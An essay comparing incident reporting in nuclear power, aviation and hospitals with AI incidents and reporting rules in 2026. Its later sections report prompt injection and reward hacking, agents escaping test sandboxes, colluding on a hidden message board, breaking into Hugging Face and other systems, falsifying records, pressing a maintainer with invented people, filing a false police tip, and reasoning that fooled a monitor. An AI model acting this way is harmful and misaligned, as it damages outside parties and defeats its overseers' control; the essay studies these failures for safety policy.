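On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Pressure in the reactor fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank that operators watched to judge how full the system was. They apparently trusted that level and cut back the emergency pumps, although the reactor was losing water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

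On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. The valve leaked for more than two hours. Meanwhile the operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core overheated. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage if they had not reduced the flow.

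Devanney's *A Little Background* describes what had happened to the earlier warning inside Babcock & Wilcox. On 1 November 1977 an engineer, Joe Kelly, suggested telling the company's customers about Davis-Besse. A colleague in the department that wrote operators' instructions replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out OK. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who headed the company's work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo. Devanney is scornful of the managers, but the exhibits at a Kemeny Commission (1979) hearing include the reply to Kelly and two memos from Dunn.

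Two people outside the company also saw the danger. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power plant operator, sent his own analysis to the manufacturer and the NRC. Neither organisation warned the utilities before the accident. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former Davis-Besse operator recalls watching the television coverage in disbelief that the staff at Three Mile Island had not known.

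The nuclear industry already had a reporting system. An NRC letter (1980) mentions a review of the event reports that plants filed from 1976 to 1978. People had noticed, reported and largely understood the problem with the valve, so more reports would probably not have helped. The NRC also had reason to expect an accident of this kind. A 1974 government study had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the regulator concentrated on. The Kemeny Commission used that study to calculate that American reactors had already run long enough for such an accident to be likely, with more than 400 reactor-years in total.

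### An approach that two crews misread

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, outside Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was about 44 miles away. The pilots thought the clearance allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The side view on their chart showed that altitude but left out the higher minimum that applied farther from the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

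Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started an anonymous reporting programme. The crew reported the near miss through it, and United warned its other pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA's pilots. It is unclear whether the FAA heard about the near miss. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says it did, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the information stayed inside United.

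Before TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mt. Weather, Virginia, in 1974, the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots might misunderstand the controllers' phrase "cleared for the approach". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described these warnings in its crash report and listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing factor. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA — 92* reprints long passages from the report.

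Two board members disagreed that the wording was the problem. They blamed the controller for leaving out an altitude limit, and the pilots for neither following the chart nor asking. Another airline's pilot had questioned his own clearance about half an hour before the crash. But even if the dissenters were right, news of United's near miss would have given the TWA crew a good reason to ask.

### Two different remedies

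In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and their union insisted that the FAA must not receive the reports, according to AOPA, an association of private pilots. NASA, which already studied human error in aviation and could not punish pilots, agreed to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

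A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

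ASRS sends alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard, but it cannot order them to act. It also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports, so pilots can learn from one another and see that somebody reads what they send.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, largely because they feared that another accident at one plant could shut down every plant. INPO studies event reports, picks out those that matter to other plants and recommends changes. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and check whether it has made the recommended changes. INPO therefore carries out the later steps, which ASRS leaves to others.

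INPO keeps its grades for each plant from the public, but chief executives see them at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. This peer pressure can be slow to work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a harsh letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better after the regulator closed the plant.

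### What improved afterwards

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and only about one in the early 1990s, by the industry's own count. Fewer shutdowns mean that fewer things are going wrong, although a shutdown is not itself an accident. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but after Three Mile Island the NRC also required better instruments, clearer emergency procedures and more training, and it posted inspectors at the plants. The utilities also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns no revenue.

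Davis-Besse shows that a plant can receive a warning and still fail to act on it. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC had written to operators about this kind of corrosion in 1988, and INPO had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years.

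The effect of reporting is just as hard to separate from other changes in aviation. Airlines had been getting safer long before ASRS. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, notes that there were 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929 and that the same accident rate would now mean more than 7,000 a year. The crash of TWA 514 also led to changes unrelated to reporting. The FAA told airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground by December 1975, four months before ASRS opened. It also told controllers to give altitude limits. In *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the FAA credits the devices with helping to cut crashes into terrain from one in 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

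NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits ASRS with contributions such as helping to shape a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical times. But NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. By the end of 2023, ASRS had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. In response to one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to repaint, enlarge and move a confusing marking. NASA chose that example, so it shows that a report can lead to a simple fix but not how often this happens.

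A good test would compare similar airlines or plants with and without incident reporting. Neither industry had an obvious comparison group, because ASRS opened to all of American aviation at once and every American nuclear utility joined INPO.

### When a near miss looks like success

The reply to Kelly's memo treated a lucky escape as proof that the operators had been right. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found the same habit in experiments published in 2008. Participants, some of them NASA staff, judged the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped a serious problem by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people were more willing to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm if they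 knew it had survived earlier storms.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People took fewer precautions against a hurricane after reading that a house had come through earlier storms undamaged. Mentioning how close the danger had come, such as a tree that fell on a neighbour's car, countered this effect. The decisions were hypothetical and nothing was at stake, so they don't show how large the effect is in a workplace.

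Data on real airlines suggest the same. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned when a near miss fitted a familiar category that had already caused accidents.

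The study measures what airlines did after events that were already recorded, so it does not isolate the effect of a reporting system. As in Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study, chance may explain some of the improvement. But chance should have improved results after both kinds of near miss, so the difference between them is fairly good evidence that airlines respond to how frightening an event looks. If so, they learn least from near misses that could reveal a new danger.

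This mistake is possible even with accurate data. Georgetown University cites automatic tracking that counted, over a month at four airports, how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, but none collided.

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within 3 seconds of possible collision | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
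| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

Atlanta had the most close calls, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. The university's summary puts Atlanta's figure 31% above Minneapolis's, but the rate calculated from these counts is about 11% lower. A manager at Memphis could take the month's high rate as a warning or as evidence that the airport's drivers and pilots are good at working close together, and the tracking data alone cannot show which is right.

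### Hospitals collect reports by the million

England began a national reporting system for hospitals and other health services in 2003. By the late 2010s it was receiving more than two million reports a year, but it still missed most of the harm. In 2007 Sari and colleagues compared staff reports with patients' notes for about 1,000 admissions to one English hospital. The notes showed 110 admissions in which care had harmed the patient, and staff had reported only six of them. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported about 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients.

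There is little evidence that incident reporting systems made patients safer. A 2015 review by Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reports had led some hospitals to change their procedures, but it found hardly any evidence that patients came to less harm. The lack of evidence may partly reflect weak studies, since a hospital that encourages reporting will record more incidents even if its care improves.

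Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, argued in 2016 that health services collect too many reports and do too little with them. He had earlier spent time with safety investigators at five large airlines and two air safety agencies. *The invisible work of risk management*, in Risk and Regulation, describes their job as mostly reviewing minor incidents and near misses. They treat a report as a reason to start asking questions. In Macrae's view, hospitals copied the reporting form but neglected the investigation. The emergency physician Robert Wears similarly complained that healthcare was missing the most important lessons from aviation, according to The Hospitalist.

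In *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety*, Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson (2015) describe a different problem, which is that hospital staff report too few near misses and have no clear definition of one. Both complaints can be true if staff report many routine events and few revealing ones. Jeffrey Cooper's small but detailed interview study of mistakes in anaesthesia supports Macrae's emphasis on investigation.

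### Why reports cannot measure danger

Voluntary safety reports, like Britain's Yellow Cards for drug reactions, cannot show how often events happen, because nobody knows what share of events people report. If the rate of events falls by half while that share doubles, the number of reports stays the same. The share can change suddenly. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how American air traffic controllers sent in far more reports after they got a new protected reporting programme. That increase does not mean that flying became that much more dangerous.

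A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports to ASRS dropped by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls a decline in members' reports an encouraging sign of better safety, but the foundation plans to watch for "reporting fatigue". Until it has checked, the decline is not evidence of either better safety or fatigue.

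Incident reports can capture far fewer events than occur. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, writes that airline pilots described about 18 close calls a year with helicopters near the airport to one reporting programme. Automatic tracking showed airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month.

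Many of those encounters were probably routine, so pilots had no reason to report them. Michigan Public (2025) gives a stricter count of 85 encounters in just over three years, or about 26 a year, with less than 1,500 feet of horizontal separation and less than 200 feet of vertical separation. Compared with that count, 18 reports a year suggests much less under-reporting, and other reporting programmes held more reports.

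Local controllers had seen the danger without a complete count. After a near miss in 2013 close to the site of the later collision, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They proposed it again in later years, and members recalled hearing little about why the FAA did not agree. The FAA also rejected their request to mark dangerous spots on pilots' charts, because it used the term "hotspots" only for areas on the ground. Its automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the events as a near midair collision.

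The helicopter operators often did not know they had set off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Pilots in the Army brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash, although they said they felt free to raise concerns. Fear was part of the problem inside the FAA. An NTSB investigator said managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's article *NTSB*.

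In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB names the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations as part of the probable cause. It asks the FAA to create a public database of close encounters, using an objective definition of the term, and to tell everyone involved in a close call while the data are still available. Both proposals would reduce reliance on what individual pilots notice and choose to report.

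### Should reporting be compulsory?

Compulsory reporting works best for events that are easy to define and hard to hide, such as the explosions that British boiler owners had to report from 1882. It can produce a nearly complete count and helps a regulator hold companies responsible. It works much less well for a near miss that only one pilot knows about, because nobody can enforce a duty to report something that left no trace. People who report only because they have to may also write as little as possible.

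*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine American industries. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while agencies without the power to punish usually run voluntary ones for learning. Few systems try to serve both enforcement and learning, because the threat of a fine discourages honest reports. The paper also notes that a regulator may not want reports that make its own work look bad, which fits what happened at Washington.

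Many industries therefore use both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Drug companies must report suspected reactions, while British doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Denmark combined the two approaches for aviation in 2001 by making reports compulsory but confidential and protecting people who reported promptly. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after it, according to a 2004 guide by an international aviation safety group. Flying in Denmark cannot have become that much more dangerous in a year, so controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported. The figures do not show whether the new reports prevented any accidents.

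### When reporting helps

Reporting is most useful when the people doing the work can recognise a failure. A pilot can tell that a chart was misleading, and an anaesthetist can see that a breathing tube has come loose, but a doctor could not have learned from one patient's heart attack that Vioxx was dangerous. The lesson also has to apply elsewhere. Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse had reactors from the same maker, and TWA and United flew the same approach to Dulles, so in each case one warning could have helped many people.

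People may not report incidents even when they don't fear punishment. Homendy cites research in which pilots said they also stayed silent because filing a report took effort and they believed nothing would change. A short form reduces the effort, but the belief is harder to change because somebody has to read the reports, act on some of them and tell the reporters what happened.

Whoever has the power to act on a recommendation also needs to respond to it. Federal law requires the US transport department to respond to NTSB recommendations within 90 days, even if it rejects them. The Washington controllers' group was informal and had no right to a response, so the FAA did not have to explain clearly how it had handled the group's proposals.

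Faster reporting would have helped most before the TWA crash, when United's warning had only six weeks to reach other airlines. The utilities could have received the Davis-Besse warning at any time in 18 months, and the FAA had more than 11 years after the 2013 near miss to move the helicopter route. In those two cases, the manufacturer and the regulators already had the information they needed, so a faster or larger reporting system would have changed little unless somebody had made them act on what they knew.

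## How quickly have AI failures been found and explained so far?

Most public knowledge of AI failures comes from news reports and accounts that developers choose to publish. Developers have much better records because they log what their models do during tests, but outsiders seldom see the logs. Several incidents in 2026 are exceptions, because their dates are known well enough to measure some of the delays in finding and explaining the failures.

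### What the incident databases hold

Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database in late 2018, using aviation and nuclear power as his models. By September 2026, its newest incident was number 1,697 and its newest report about an incident was number 7,977. The numbering may have gaps, so these figures only roughly indicate the database's size.

The reports of the five incidents at the top of its front page that month came from news sites and a prosecutor's press release. Two were about American police officers who used licence-plate cameras to track women, one was about a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and one was about a student who used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children in Zurich. In all four, someone misused a system that did roughly what its user wanted. In the fifth, a note-taking program malfunctioned and added a false claim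 about drug use to a patient's medical record.

Misuse that ends in an arrest is easy to find, but a database is likely to miss most cases in which a user believes a wrong answer, because those lead to no arrest and probably no article.

The AI Incident Database's dates also don't reliably show how long failures took to discover. One of the police cases was in the news in October 2022 but appeared on the database's front page as a new entry in September 2026. The database's *Claude* page dates a break-in by a Claude model to 30 July 2026, the day its developer, Anthropic, disclosed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the earliest of the incidents disclosed that day dated back to April.

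The OECD runs a monitor that also follows the news and uses AI to write its summaries. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), covers a laboratory finding that had harmed nobody. A rise in the monitor's total could therefore reflect more published research or more interest from journalists.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but few have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability, since an honest account of how a product hurt someone would help the victim's lawyers. Governments already collect reports of software flaws, which most companies accept, but collecting reports of harm could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents.

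### Two failure modes with known causes

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, about two years after OpenAI began offering its GPT-3 model to other companies. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack that makes a database run text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives both as one stream of text, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will treat a sentence in an email as information rather than an order.

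People understood this cause almost at once. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, put prompt injection first in its 2023 list of risks for applications built on language models, so the codification lag was about a year. But nobody has a complete remedy. Developers screen incoming text, limit what a model may do, ask a person to approve risky steps and train models to favour their users' instructions. In October 2025 a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported breaking 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. The team tailored its attacks to each defence, which a casual attacker might not do. Limits on what a model may do can also still reduce the damage when other defences fail.

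Models still had a similar weakness in July 2026. During the attack described below, one of OpenAI's models wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another model posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. As in a prompt injection, the model treated a message from a source with no authority as an order. The case was not typical, though, because nobody had hidden the message and the model's own task gave it a reason to continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

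Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing its task as intended, is an older problem. OpenAI cites its own work from a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. The general cause was clear even then. Training rewarded points, but the designers wanted the program to finish the race. Developers can fix a scoring system once they spot the trick, but a fix may cover only one task, and more capable models find more complicated tricks.

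OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack and found that attempts to find hidden files and test code had become more common during the run, and that training had rewarded them. Cheating may also spread into other behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking, in which an experimental model hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools without being trained to do either.

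Some protections seem to work when developers use them. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its model would break into infrastructure. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which were missing from the original tests. OpenAI designed this test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the protections might be less effective against a failure it did not expect.

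Engineers have known the general cause of prompt injection and reward hacking for years but are still looking for a remedy good enough to adopt everywhere. Both failure modes spend most of their time in this stage, which the three lags do not measure well. With buffer overflows, by contrast, programmers have a good remedy but have been slow to adopt it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they used computer tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI intended to keep them offline and apart from one another. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These estimates come from METR's *Brief independent investigation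 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

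OpenAI had several warnings. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and an internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, people inside the company had seen the danger, but those who decided to carry on did not take it into account.

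Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered its main systems on 11 July and it cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours, which it says would usually take days. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had not identified whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its systems, OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

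OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### How long did noticing take?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, using seven models that AISI had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

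Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems, sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and filed visa applications on a US government website. All dates below are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Noticed by those running the models | Affected parties told | First public account | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 26 August |
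| AISI's hacking exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 23 October |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 9 September |
| Earlier Claude break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Preliminary only |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Unclear | 9 October | Same report |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | Unclear | 9 October | Same report |

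The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days and was made public 11 days later. Similarly, the first three break-ins by Claude models went unnoticed for up to nearly four months and were made public six days after they were noticed. AISI was much quicker. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

The people affected often did not know that anything had gone wrong. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion. The false homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam, and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody knew it existed until Anthropic found it in its own logs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay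 "unacceptable".

Even a careful search can miss incidents. Anthropic first checked 141,006 test runs, but it overlooked a set of records that contained the January break-in. It then searched about 481 million records and reported on 9 September that it had found no other case as serious. The police tip came to light 19 days later. The records searched may not have included it, or Anthropic may have found it and ranked it as minor. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic did not say how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year.

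Exposure is hard to define for AI as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's figure covers runs in which a model might have had it. AISI's nine runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used.

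### Can investigators say why?

Investigators established the practical causes quickly. In Anthropic's break-ins, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the model connected to the internet, although the model had been told in its instructions that it was offline. At AISI, an error in some instructions led agents to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. The error cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs without it.

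Explaining why the models did not stop has been harder. On 30 July Anthropic said its models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation and admitted it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

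The second explanation has better evidence. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its record and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unmistakable. If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, evidence against that mistake should have made attacks less common.

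*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from AISI's replays. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper also reports similar results for other companies' models, so the problem is probably not specific to Anthropic's training.

The Comet's investigators had to build a water tank and wait for a cabin to crack. AI investigators have the big advantage of being able to rerun the same model many times, changing one detail at a time. But a replay is a simulation, so a model that calls it one is correct. In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)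 reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise a test. To settle this, researchers would need a replay that the model could not tell from reality.

Nobody has traced the behaviour to a definite cause in training, and Anthropic found no single source when it looked for one. Biased reasoning appeared in its training records but did not become more common as training went on. Adding training exercises that reward good conduct reduced it, so Anthropic may have a partial remedy before it knows the cause, as boiler inspectors did with the pressure test. OpenAI believes its agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams, but METR's investigators could not check this because their investigation did not cover training.

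Interpretability researchers also study a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's September analysis found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. In December 2026 the company's interpretability team said that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A model's written reasoning can also mislead the software that reads it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed Mythos 5's break-in because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too.

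The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. The investigation did not cover the company's response to the earlier warnings. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, although the examples the team found were small and obvious.

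### Do other developers learn in time?

OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic almost immediately. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, and Anthropic began its search on 23 July and found its first three incidents the next day. This was very fast by the standards of the older cases. United's warning about the approach to Dulles, for example, had not reached TWA after six weeks.

The same disclosure did not protect AISI. Mythos 5 began acting against real people on 25 July, two days after Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, and it is unclear whether it warned AISI sooner. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

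Anthropic also had trouble applying the lesson to its own work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates 19 of the 20 visa applications to August, after the company had published its July findings. Agents filed the applications after practice websites failed to load, according to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. The July findings were about hacking exercises, while these agents were practising ordinary web tasks. In October Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring worked.

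METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models and study their training data. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with access to its staff and to records from outside the incident dates.

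## Will the AI incident-reporting rules speed up learning?

The public learned about the AI break-ins of 2026 because companies, victims and a government tester disclosed them. The European Union and California already had laws on reporting AI incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, concludes that these laws have important gaps. US federal agencies have since issued guidance, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

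### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One of them, Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Suppliers must report any "serious incident", in which a system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 will have little to apply to before then.

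Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers who sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and to analyse its root cause.

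California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) set out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Two involve a death or injury that results either from someone gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

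| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives reports | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National regulators | In practice, December 2027 or later |
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | January 2026 |
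| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | In New York, a new state office called DIGIT | Start of 2027 |
| US federal guidance | Any developer that chooses to | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 |

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose them immediately, though there was no standard way to do so. A few days later the task force asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a reporting process, and the day after that three agencies published voluntary guidance (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

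NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that was not a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Actions that an attacker prompted, for example by prompt injection, do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The document's ten practices include monitoring agents, keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this the government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models, but companies do not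 have to follow it.

### Would the rules have caught the Hugging Face attack?

California officials said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The deception category comes closest, because some agents had falsified records, but SB 53 counts deception only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

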